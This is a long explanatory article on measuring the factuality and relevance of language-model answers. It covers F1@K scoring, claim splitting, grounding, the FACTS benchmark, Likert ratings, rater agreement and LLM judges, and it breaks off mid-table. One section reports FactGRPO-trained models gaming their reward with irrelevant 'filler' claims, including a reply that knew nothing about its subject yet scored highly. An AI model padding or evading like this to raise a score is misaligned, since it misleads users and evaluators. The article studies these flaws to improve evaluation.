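F1@K does not stop padding from raising an answer's score. Suppose the honey answer also contained ten truisms such as "Honey is a food" and "Jars can hold honey." Its precision would rise from 80% to 90% and its F1@10 from 0.80 to 0.95, although its advice about babies would still be wrong. Padding stops improving recall once S reaches K, but it can still improve precision.

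This matters more when developers train on the score. FactGRPO, another training method that Amatya and colleagues tested, uses a reward whose main term is S / (1 + T). When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of their FactGRPO models replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 on the factuality term and zero on the relevance term, which could have added only 0.1 at most.

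They call supported but irrelevant claims "filler" and found some in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in its reward. The results show that the reward rises with the amount of filler, but not that this short training run taught the model to add it. The other models that wrote long biographies had filler in 36% to 46% of them, so FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range.

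Omission is harder to detect than brevity or padding. An answer with ten true claims about honey and coughs gets full marks on precision and F1@10 even if it doesn't mention babies, and a parent who relies on it could give honey to a six-month-old. To catch the omission, someone has to decide in advance which facts a good answer must contain.

### One dangerous error in an average

The honey answer would also score 80% if its advice about babies were right and its claim about Egyptian beekeeping were wrong. Precision gives both errors the same weight, and that weight shrinks as the answer gets longer. In a fifty-claim answer with no other errors, wrong advice about babies would lower the score by two percentage points.

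One alternative is to fail a response if any of its claims is wrong. The honey answer would then score zero, which is sensible, but so would an answer whose only error was the date of an Egyptian papyrus. The rule also penalizes long answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, a ten-claim answer passes about 82% of the time and a fifty-claim answer about 36%.

It is probably better to label severity separately. The tester marks which claims could cause harm if someone acted on them, and reports how many of those are wrong alongside the overall precision. This takes more work and some judgment about what counts as harmful, but no average can reflect severity unless the labels record it.

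### How much the instrument moves the score

In a study published in October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of five methods for training models to be more factual, first in each method's original setup and then in a common one. For the common test, they applied every method to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used VeriScore to score its responses to 495 biography requests and 253 other fact-seeking instructions.

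None of the five methods reproduced in full. In the common test, only FAITH, with its three-word answers, and FactGRPO, with one gain of 0.017 in F1@K, clearly beat the untrained model. FactGRPO's gain was no longer statistically significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

The study isn't strong evidence that the methods don't work. The researchers trained each one only once, on a small model, and often for much less time than the original developers had. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training. Their findings about measurement depend less on these shortcuts, because they come from scoring the same responses in different ways:

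| Change in measurement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other instructions |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the ranking changes |
| Use a different K | F1@K can move by more than 0.1 |
| Leave out responses with no claims instead of giving them zero | FAITH's precision on the other instructions rises from 10% to 78% |

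The first two rows describe the models that wrote long answers. Their precision stayed within about seven points of the untrained model's, so the choice of evidence source, which most readers would skip over, changed precision nearly three times as much as the largest difference in training did.

The instrument also gives different results when it scores the same responses again. Two scoring runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. In a separate check with SAFE, evaluating one model twice on 64 prompts gave scores 1.5 points apart, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. An apparent gain of 2.7 points for another of the methods, FactAlign, was therefore within this noise. The researchers then scored the trained and untrained models together on the same 190 prompts and again found a gain of 2.7 points, this time with an interval from 1.3 to 4.2. Comparing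 the models prompt by prompt in one session reduced the noise enough to make the gain credible.

Two of the researchers checked VeriScore's accuracy by labelling 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether the claim was supported in 78% of cases, and both judged 24 of the 300 not to be claims at all. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "not supported" labels. If those shares applied to the untrained model's biographies, its measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. This estimate is loose because the sample was small and deliberately balanced between labels, but it suggests that low precision can reflect failed checks as much as false statements.

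### Where one claim ends and the next begins

Some of this instability comes from the first step, because there is more than one valid way to split an answer into claims. If the splitter separates "mainly fructose and glucose" into two claims, the honey answer scores 9 out of 11, or 82%. If it merges the two claims about coughs into one, and does the same with the two about Egypt, the answer scores 6 out of 8, or 75%.

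A splitter can also change what a response says. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that it may turn a false statement into a true one, which then passes the check and raises the score. For example, it might write "Honey is safe for children from twelve months" when the response said six months. It can also turn a true statement into a false one. Tran and colleagues point out that losing a single name or date can reverse a verdict.

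Huang proposes checking whether the splitter's claims together cover the original text, whether the text supports each claim, and whether the claims avoid repeating one another. Repetition inflates scores. For example, Amatya and colleagues found a biography in which VeriScore gave separate credit for near-identical statements that the subject was a community leader.

These arguments and examples don't measure how much splitting changes a factuality score, but there is some evidence that it affects the accuracy of fact-checking. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 system called DAD, whose developers trained a splitter to suit a particular checker and gained up to 6.24 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label). The best size for a claim seems to depend on the checker.

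Another option is to split answers less, as *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does by starting from whole sentences. It links the people, things and dates in each sentence, and checks the sentence as a unit if those links form a simple structure. Otherwise it checks each link, then rewrites and searches again only for the parts it couldn't settle. On a test set of 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses and two specialist benchmarks, the method had the best average score with each of five underlying models.

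Scoring whole sentences keeps claims in context, but it makes the score depend on punctuation. Four of the six checkable sentences about honey have full support, for a score of 67%. If the writer had joined the advice about babies to the sentence before it, the score would be three out of five, or 60%.

### Grounding is not truth

A response is grounded if a supplied document supports it, whether or not the document is true. Suppose a nursery's AI assistant answers parents' questions from a leaflet that wrongly states that babies can have honey from six months. If a parent asks when their baby can have honey and the assistant answers "from six months", the response is grounded but incorrect.

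| Reply | Grounded in the leaflet? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "From six months." | Yes | No |
| "Not before twelve months." | No | Yes |
| "The leaflet gives six months." | Yes | Yes, as a description of the leaflet |
| "The leaflet gives six months, but doctors advise waiting until twelve." | Only the first half | Yes |

The last reply is the best one for the parent, but a strict grounding test would fail it because its medical advice isn't in the leaflet. The first reply would pass. The third is grounded and literally true, but it could still lead to the same harm as the first.

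Grounding is still a useful metric when users need to know what a document says. A lawyer who wants a summary of a contract needs to know what it contains, including its mistakes, so a model that silently corrected them would be doing the job badly. But a grounding score can't show that users will get true information unless someone has also checked the documents. When both grounding and truth matter, a tester can label each claim twice, once against the supplied document and once against independent evidence. The tester can then see when a false claim came from the document and when the model added a true claim that the document doesn't support.

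The same problem arises with AI-written research reports, which cite dozens of sources. Checking each claim against its citation tests grounding. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that this check misses claims without a citation, and that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

Checking claims against the wider literature is very hard, even for specialists. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level experts to check reports on research questions in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among the real ones. About four fifths of the hidden claims contained planted errors. The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have mislabelled at least 24% of the planted errors, even if they also got every true claim wrong.

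The researchers then asked the experts to settle disputes instead. AI agents checked the same claims and submitted evidence wherever they disagreed with the existing label, and the expert decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. People may well be better at settling a dispute than at finding every error unaided, though the experts also reviewed the same claims several more times.

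Tools that read whole documents do better on the resulting benchmark. Huang and colleagues' own checker does this and was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, which was designed for simpler facts. Checkers of this kind also helped to revise the benchmark's labels, so some of that lead may come from similarities in how they check claims.

### The FACTS suite

Google researchers have built a set of tests that keeps several of these kinds of factuality apart. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced it on December 9, 2025, with the data-science platform Kaggle running the leaderboard. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

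- Grounding gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each fail a response if any of its informative claims lacks support in the document.
- Multimodal has 1,522 questions about images. People wrote a list of facts for each question and marked the essential ones. A response must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing.
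- Parametric has 2,104 closed-book trivia questions with answers in Wikipedia. The developers kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong.
- Search has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without looking things up, and gives every model the same search engine.

The Grounding test also fails evasive answers. If a user asks for the main reasons why revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may be fully grounded, but it fails because it gives no reasons. The Multimodal test checks for omissions more directly, by comparing answers with a list of essential facts. It would detect a missing warning about babies in an answer about honey, but only if the list included that warning.

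The FACTS score is the plain average of accuracy on the four parts. These are five of the fifteen models in the December 2025 results:

| Model | FACTS score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
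| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on Grounding, so someone who mainly summarized documents would have had a reason to keep the older model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same average, but GPT-5 is about 14 points ahead on Search and 7 behind on Parametric. GPT-5 mini did very poorly on Parametric, where it abstained on 68% of the questions, but respectably on Search. Parametric and Search use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't show exactly how much searching helps.

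An otherwise accurate response can fail on Multimodal because of one small error. One response about a mural by the artist Kay Rosen covered all four essential facts but failed because it described her signature as white text in the mural, when her name is in black text below it. This strictness partly explains why every model scored under 50% on Multimodal.

The Grounding scores depend on rather weak judges. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and their figures imply that people found 68 of these ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the 68 as grounded, and GPT-5 accepted 22. Across all the responses, Gemini agreed with people on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%. A judge that called everything grounded would have agreed on 79% but caught no errors, so it was sensible of Cheng and colleagues to choose their judges by macro-F1, which gives grounded and ungrounded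 responses equal weight. But by the formula for grader error, these judges would shrink a true ten-point gap between two models to three or four points, even if their error rates were the same for both models.

Google's models do well in a test that Google designed and that relies heavily on Gemini as a judge. The evidence of favouritism is mixed. On Parametric, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a panel of judges from three companies did not change the rankings. Parts of the Search test also put Gemini at a disadvantage, because the developers removed questions that Gemini models could answer.

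By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led two parts of the leaderboard, with 85.6% on Search and 78.9% on Parametric, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Both scores are about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Google has since released Gemini 4, so both sets of scores are for earlier models.

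## Rating relevance on a Likert scale

A response can pass every factual check and still not answer the question. Testers use relevance ratings to catch this.

Answer relevance is the degree to which the content of a response addresses what the prompt asks for. It is easy to confuse with other qualities. A response is topical if it is about the same subject as the prompt, complete if it covers everything the prompt asks for, useful if it helps the user achieve their goal, and true if its claims are correct.

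Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk, and how do I stop the shell cracking?"

| Reply | Relevance (1 to 5) | Complete? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the fridge." | 1 | No | Yes |
| "Twenty minutes, and use an egg straight from the freezer." | 5 | Yes | No |
| "About six minutes." | 5 | No | Yes |
| A page on the history of breakfast, with "six minutes, and lower it in gently" near the end | 2 | Yes | Yes |

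The fridge reply is on topic but answers a different question. The freezer reply gives bad advice, but it addresses both parts of the question and nothing else, so the error should lower its factuality score, not its relevance rating. Usefulness also depends on the user. For someone high in the Andes, where water boils at a lower temperature, boiling an egg for six minutes could leave the white half raw.

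Justified refusals score low on relevance. If someone asks how to read their sister's private messages, "I can't help with that" may be the right reply, but it contains nothing the user asked for, so its relevance is 1. Including it in the average would penalize the model for behaving well. It is better to label refusals separately, leave them out of the relevance score and report how many there were.

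Published definitions disagree about several of these cases. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi tested a chatbot that answers questions about education reports. They rated relevance by whether the question requires the facts in the response, and separately rated informativeness by whether the response includes all the required facts. One Microsoft guide also keeps completeness separate, but another Microsoft page defines relevance as accuracy, completeness and direct relevance together. "About six minutes" would score well under the narrow definition and worse under the broad one.

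The rating guidelines in *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for the statistics language R, give 1 for a fully relevant answer, 0.5 for a partially relevant one and 0 for an irrelevant or evasive one. An answer gets 0.5 if it omits an important component or contains a lot of irrelevant material. An incomplete answer and a padded one would therefore get the same score, and a developer couldn't tell from it whether the model should say more or less.

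### Relevance in search evaluation

Search engineers have long graded the relevance of documents, but their grades mean something different from Likert ratings. On the scale in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a passage gets a 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, a 2 if it has some answer, perhaps hidden among extraneous information, and a 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the query. Raters imagine writing an answer themselves, and give a 2 if they would use anything in the passage.

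The history of breakfast would score 2 out of 3 as a search result but only 2 out of 5 as a chatbot's response. That seems fair, because the history's author wasn't writing for this user, whereas a chatbot would be and could have left out the material the user didn't need.

Search evaluation also scores a ranked list. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) explains that graded judgments make finer metrics such as nDCG possible. In its usual form, nDCG divides each document's grade by a discount that grows further down the list, so a document in third place counts half as much as it would in first. It then compares the total with the total for the best possible order. A single response has no position in a list, so its rating can't be weighted this way.

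### What Likert proposed

In 1929, Thurstone and Chave published a way to measure attitudes in which many judges sorted statements into piles spaced at intervals that looked equal. Rensis Likert proposed a shortcut in 1932. According to Ferguson, in *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction*, Likert dropped the judges and derived a value for each response from the answers of the people under study. A simpler version numbered the degrees of agreement and disagreement from 1 to 5.

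Likert added up or averaged each person's answers to several related statements. Strictly speaking, the whole set is a Likert scale, and each statement with its answer options is a Likert item. "Rate the relevance of this response from 1 to 5" is therefore a single item, although many people call it a Likert scale. An evaluator could build a Likert scale for relevance by asking raters how much they agree with statements such as "The response answers the question I asked" and "Little of the response is off the point", then adding up each rater's answers.

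### Whether to average the ratings

Ratings are ordinal data, so they have an order but no known distances between them. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Interval data, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius, have equal steps. An average rating makes sense as a measure of relevance only if the steps are at least roughly equal.

Mean Likert ratings can rank models in the wrong order when the rater doesn't treat the points as equally spaced. For example, a rater who saves 5 for exceptional responses might value the five points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. If model X gets ten 4s and model Y gets six 5s and four 2s, X has the higher mean rating, 4.0 against 3.8, but Y has the higher mean value to the rater, 4.0 against 3.0.

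*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) makes this argument for text-generating systems in general. It also cites a review in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated them as interval data, and only one justified doing so. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke analysed real ratings of two films. Treating the ratings as interval data strongly favoured one film, while an ordinal model, which fitted the data much better, strongly favoured the other.

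The best case for averaging comes from Carifio and Perla, in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*. They cite simulations in which the F-test, a standard test for comparing means, gave sound results even when the data broke most of its assumptions. They also cite evidence that a scale of at least eight reasonably related items behaves like interval data, even if its individual items don't. They warn that the usual ordinal tests are more likely to miss real effects. *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* likewise argues that studies going back to the 1930s show methods like the F-test to be robust. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), a study of text generation, reported mean ratings based on these arguments.

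Most relevance ratings come from a single item, and Carifio and Perla write that researchers should analyse a single item only very rarely. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, report that researchers still disagree about summed scales but largely agree that they shouldn't treat single items as interval data. Yet when they reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps.

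A robust test rarely gives a false positive when comparing mean ratings, but it can't show whether those means put the models in the right order. With ten thousand ratings in the same proportions, X would still have a higher mean than Y, whether or not that order is right. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) similarly distinguishes measurement assumptions from statistical ones, and advises researchers to check whether the statistical assumptions are plausible instead of banning whole classes of analysis.

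### Two models with the same mean

Suppose raters score 100 responses from each of two models. One model gets a 3 every time, and the other gets fifty 1s and fifty 5s.

| | Steady | Hit-and-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 3 (halfway between 1 and 5) |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 0% | 50% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 0% | 50% |

The steady model may only need to cut its padding, while the hit-and-miss model answers half the questions perfectly and fails to address the rest. Neither the mean nor the median distinguishes them, and the hit-and-miss model's median is a rating that nobody gave. A single changed rating can also shift the median sharply. If one of the hit-and-miss model's 1s became a 5, its median would rise from 3 to 5, while its mean would rise only to 3.04. The full distribution shows the difference between the models and takes up little space in a report.

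An ordinal regression model is a more formal alternative. It assumes that the rater has a continuous sense of how relevant a response is, and that cutpoints divide it into the five ratings. Syiem and Velloso explain how the proportions of ratings determine the cutpoints. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67, with 25% below it. To compare two models, let d be the second model's advantage on this hidden scale (zero for the first model). Then:

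P(rating ≤ k) = F(τₖ − d)

Here τₖ is the cutpoint above rating k, and F(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The cutpoints can be any distance apart, so the model doesn't require equal steps between ratings.

This basic version wouldn't separate the two models in the table either. It assumes that they differ only by a shift, and the best estimate of the shift is zero. It would predict 25% 1s, 50% 3s and 25% 5s for both models, which matches neither. A version that also estimates each model's spread would detect the difference, though with data this extreme the spread estimates would tend to zero and infinity.

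Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend a check before any comparison of averages. For each point on the scale, the tester calculates the share of each model's ratings at or below it. If one model's share is never higher than the other's, and is lower at least once, its ratings are better overall. The dispute about averaging then doesn't affect which model ranks higher, because any spacing of the points gives the same order. The steady and hit-and-miss models fail the check, and so do X and Y, so the tester has to decide how much worse a 1 is than a 3. That depends on how much an irrelevant answer harms the user.

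When models do differ mainly by a shift, ordinal regression can detect smaller differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated studies based on real ratings of generated text. An ordinal model with 50 texts was about as likely to detect a true difference as a linear model with 100. They generated the simulated ratings from ordinal models, which somewhat favors the ordinal analysis, but the reduction in texts needed is large enough to be worthwhile.

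### Designing the item

Text-generation researchers most often use five-point scales, according to Howcroft and Rieser, but 3, 4, 6 and 7 points are also common. Extra points help only if responses spread out over them. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), raters scored summaries for repetition on a seven-point item, and most scores were 7 because most summaries had no repetition.

Clear labels probably matter more than the number of points. An older Microsoft scale labels 2 as "mostly lacks relevance" and 3 as "partially relevant", which leaves raters to work out where one ends and the other begins. Labels that describe something visible are easier to apply:

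1. Nothing in the response addresses the question.
2. A small part of it does.
3. About half of it does.
4. Most of it does.
5. All of it does.

Howcroft and Rieser cite a case in which researchers had the same texts rated again with more detailed instructions, and the raters agreed with each other more. Examples help too. Abeysinghe and Circi gave their evaluators sample responses for ratings of 1, 3 and 5, but left them to work out 2 and 4.

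The midpoint of an agree-disagree item is usually neutral. *Likert Scale* (2019), a teaching note from the business school BINUS, explains that an even number of points removes the midpoint and forces a choice. On the relevance scale above, 3 has a meaning of its own, so there is less reason to remove it. Raters who don't understand the question may also choose 3, but a separate "can't judge" option keeps those cases out of the data.

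The order of responses affects their ratings because a mediocre response can look good after three terrible ones, and because raters get tired. Testers therefore shuffle the responses, and they also hide which model wrote each one. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, did both, and also hid the automatic scores and the other raters' scores. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) randomized the order, let each rater score at most 20 texts, and used separate items for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality.

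Separate items show which quality is lacking, but raters may still respond to something no item mentions. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own study, in which eight models summarized Bangla sentences in one to five emojis and three people rated how well the emojis captured the emotion. Each additional emoji raised the rating by about 0.16 points, and the best and worst models differed by only 0.34 points. When the researchers compared only summaries with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first. Testers can run the same check on relevance ratings by comparing only responses of similar length.

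### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, score the same five responses:

| Response | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

They give the same rating 60% of the time, but some of that could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

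The expected disagreement comes from pairing each of Ana's ratings with each of Ben's, which makes 25 pairs. Plain kappa counts every difference as 1, however large. The observed disagreement is 2/5 = 0.4 and the expected disagreement is 0.8, so κ = 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Unweighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily, usually by the size of the difference or by its square. With squared differences, the observed disagreement is still 0.4, because Ana and Ben never differ by more than one point, but the expected disagreement rises to 4.4, so κ = 1 − 0.4/4.4 = 0.91. With unsquared differences, κ is 0.76. The same ten ratings can give a kappa of 0.50, 0.76 or 0.91, so a kappa reported without its weights isn't very informative.

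Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus observed over expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled ratings. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when nobody has time to rate everything. Its ordinal version measures the distance between two points on the scale by how many ratings fall between them, so it doesn't assume equal steps. For Ana and Ben, it is 0.91.

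Correlation can't replace weighted kappa or ordinal alpha, because it ignores whether one rater consistently scores higher than another. If Ana rates three responses 1, 2 and 3, and Ben rates them 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is a perfect 1. But weighted kappa with squared differences is 0.25, and ordinal alpha is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Sadab and Sakhawat's three raters also differed in their average ratings, which were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Sadab and Sakhawat first described correlations of about 0.17 as low but positive agreement, then calculated an ordinal alpha of 0.014.

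The share of ratings within one point of each other can also overstate how well raters agree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the overall similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, and two raters were within one point of each other 78% of the time. Two people choosing ratings uniformly at random would be within one point 52% of the time. When raters saw a pair again, they repeated their own exact rating in only 16 of 24 cases.

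Agreement about relevance can be low. Abeysinghe and Circi had one expert and one novice rate the responses to 40 questions, and alpha was 0.31 for relevance and 0.12 for correctness. But comparisons of models can still be reliable when agreement on individual responses is low, because random disagreements largely cancel out in an average. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, ratings of coherence had an alpha of only 0.22, but their split-half reliability, which compares the results from two halves of the data, was 0.96.

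Adding prompts doesn't cancel out a rater's consistent preference for one model. In the emoji study, removing one of the three raters changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that reliable rankings would need 27 raters for their 290 sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. A tester with a small panel can at least recalculate the ranking leaving out each rater in turn.

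### Ratings or preferences

Raters can compare two responses and choose the more relevant one instead of scoring each response. This removes one source of disagreement, because a lenient rater and a strict one can still make the same choice. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were more alike when they compared the paintings in pairs, but some raters never declared a tie, while others declared one in about a quarter of comparisons.

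A preference shows which of two responses is better, but not how good either one is. If one reply to the egg question is about fridges and the other is about hens, one will win or they will tie, and neither result shows that both are useless. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) notes that rankings also don't show how much better one response is than another. It describes cases in which ratings favoured one response and direct comparison favoured the other, so the two methods may not measure quite the same thing. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since ten models make 45 pairs for every prompt.

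Modest evidence suggests that people judge texts more reliably when they compare them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. The table shows their agreement on which of two translations was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
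|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement improved very little when translators only chose the better translation. It improved greatly only when they saw both texts and also marked the errors, perhaps because this made them justify their choice. All three methods ranked the translation systems stably, and choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. None of the methods used a Likert item for single translations, so these results are only indirect evidence about relevance ratings.

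*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* compared Likert ratings with rankings. Rankings were more reliable for coherence but not for repetition, and the two methods put the systems in compatible orders. Raters' tastes still differ when they compare outputs instead of scoring them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts.

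Preferences work well for testing whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, especially when the difference is small. Ratings are needed to tell whether either version is good enough to use, and ratings on separate items can show what to fix. Abeysinghe and Circi tried both methods on their chatbot. Evaluators preferred its answers to human-written ones 47% of the time on average. The developers couldn't tell from this what to improve, so they turned to separate ratings for relevance, correctness and the other qualities.

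## Language models as relevance raters

Reliable human ratings can take a large panel, so testers often have a language model rate relevance instead. The scores then depend on how they prompt this model judge. For the egg question, the instructions might read:

> Rate how much of the response addresses the question, from 1 (none of it) to 5 (all of it). Ignore whether the response is true or complete. First write two sentences on which parts address the question. Then give the rating as a whole number.

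The question and the response follow. Without the second sentence, the judge would have no instruction on whether "About six minutes" should lose points for not addressing the cracked shell.

Some testers give the judge a reference answer. This helps when the judge lacks information about the subject, but it makes the judge more likely to mark down a relevant answer for being wrong, as Microsoft's second relevance scale does.

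The judge gives its reasoning before the rating because reasoning given afterwards could only justify a number it had already chosen. Soumik (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* on 400 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences. Reasoning before rating raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other four judges.

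Anything else in the prompt can also affect the score. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers from a system that searches Korean policy reports. The judge's input at first included a record of the system's own fact-checking step. When they removed the record, some grades changed, although the answers were identical.

### One number or a weighted average

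A judge normally returns a single number. If the tester can see the probability p(k) that the judge gave to each possible score k, they can calculate an average instead:

score = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose the judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another response a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1, which reflects the higher probability of a 5 for the first response.

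Calculating a rating from the judge's token probabilities is often impossible in practice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, most of which don't reveal token probabilities. A tester can get a rough substitute by averaging several sampled ratings.

The probabilities may also contain little information. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that four small judges gave their chosen label an average probability above 95% on yes-or-no relevance questions, whether the label was right or wrong. If a judge gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.98 and a rating of 5 a probability of 0.02, the weighted average is 4.02, which is barely more informative than 4.

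### Choosing the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared rating scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items on all three scales, with 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Raters could use fractions. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, so they were less likely to remember their earlier ratings.

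The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It divides the variation in a set of ratings into real differences between items (V_item), differences in how generous the raters are (V_rater) and whatever is left over (V_rest). For a single rater,

ICC = V_item / (V_item + V_rater + V_rest)

For the average of k raters, the last two terms shrink:

ICC = V_item / (V_item + (V_rater + V_rest) / k)

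In the earlier example, Ana rated three responses 1, 2 and 3, and Ben rated them 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings correlate perfectly, but V_item is 1, V_rater is 2 and V_rest is 0, so the ICC is 0.33 for one rater and 0.5 for the average of the two.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. With 150 items, the small difference between 0–5 and 0–100 could be due to chance. The evidence against 0–10 is stronger, since it had the lowest agreement on five of the six benchmarks, although it had the highest on MT-Bench.

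The type of task mattered much more than the scale. These are the ICCs on the 0–5 scale:

| Benchmark | Task | Among 12 people | Among 6 models | Human average with model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 |
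| MT-Bench | Quality of open-ended answers | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 |

SummEval is the closest of these to a relevance test because its raters consider how well a summary captures the key content. The models agreed with one another least on SummEval. The figures for models measure agreement among six different models, not how consistent one model is when it repeats a rating.

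The people have a slight advantage in this table, because an average of twelve raters is more reliable than an average of six. By the formula above, six people would still have an ICC of about 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.87 on SummEval, while a single model would have only about 0.2 on either. A tester who relies on a single model for this kind of task could therefore get quite different scores by switching to another. Across all the tasks, GPT-4o agreed more closely with the human average (ICC 0.816) than Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did (0.596).

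The ICC can be low even when the scores are close. MT-Bench had the lowest ICC of the six benchmarks, but also the smallest gap between the human and model averages, about 0.4 points out of 5. When most responses deserve similar scores, V_item is small, and even minor disagreements reduce the ICC a lot. Reporting the gap between the averages alongside the ICC is therefore useful.

### Inflated relevance scores

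Yu and colleagues tested whether language models rate relevance too generously. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B search queries and passages from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a long-running search evaluation. Human assessors had already labelled each passage as non-relevant (0), related (1), highly relevant (2) or perfectly relevant (3). The models chose either from these four grades or between relevant and non-relevant.

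| Across the four models and two years | Four grades | Binary |
|---|---|---|
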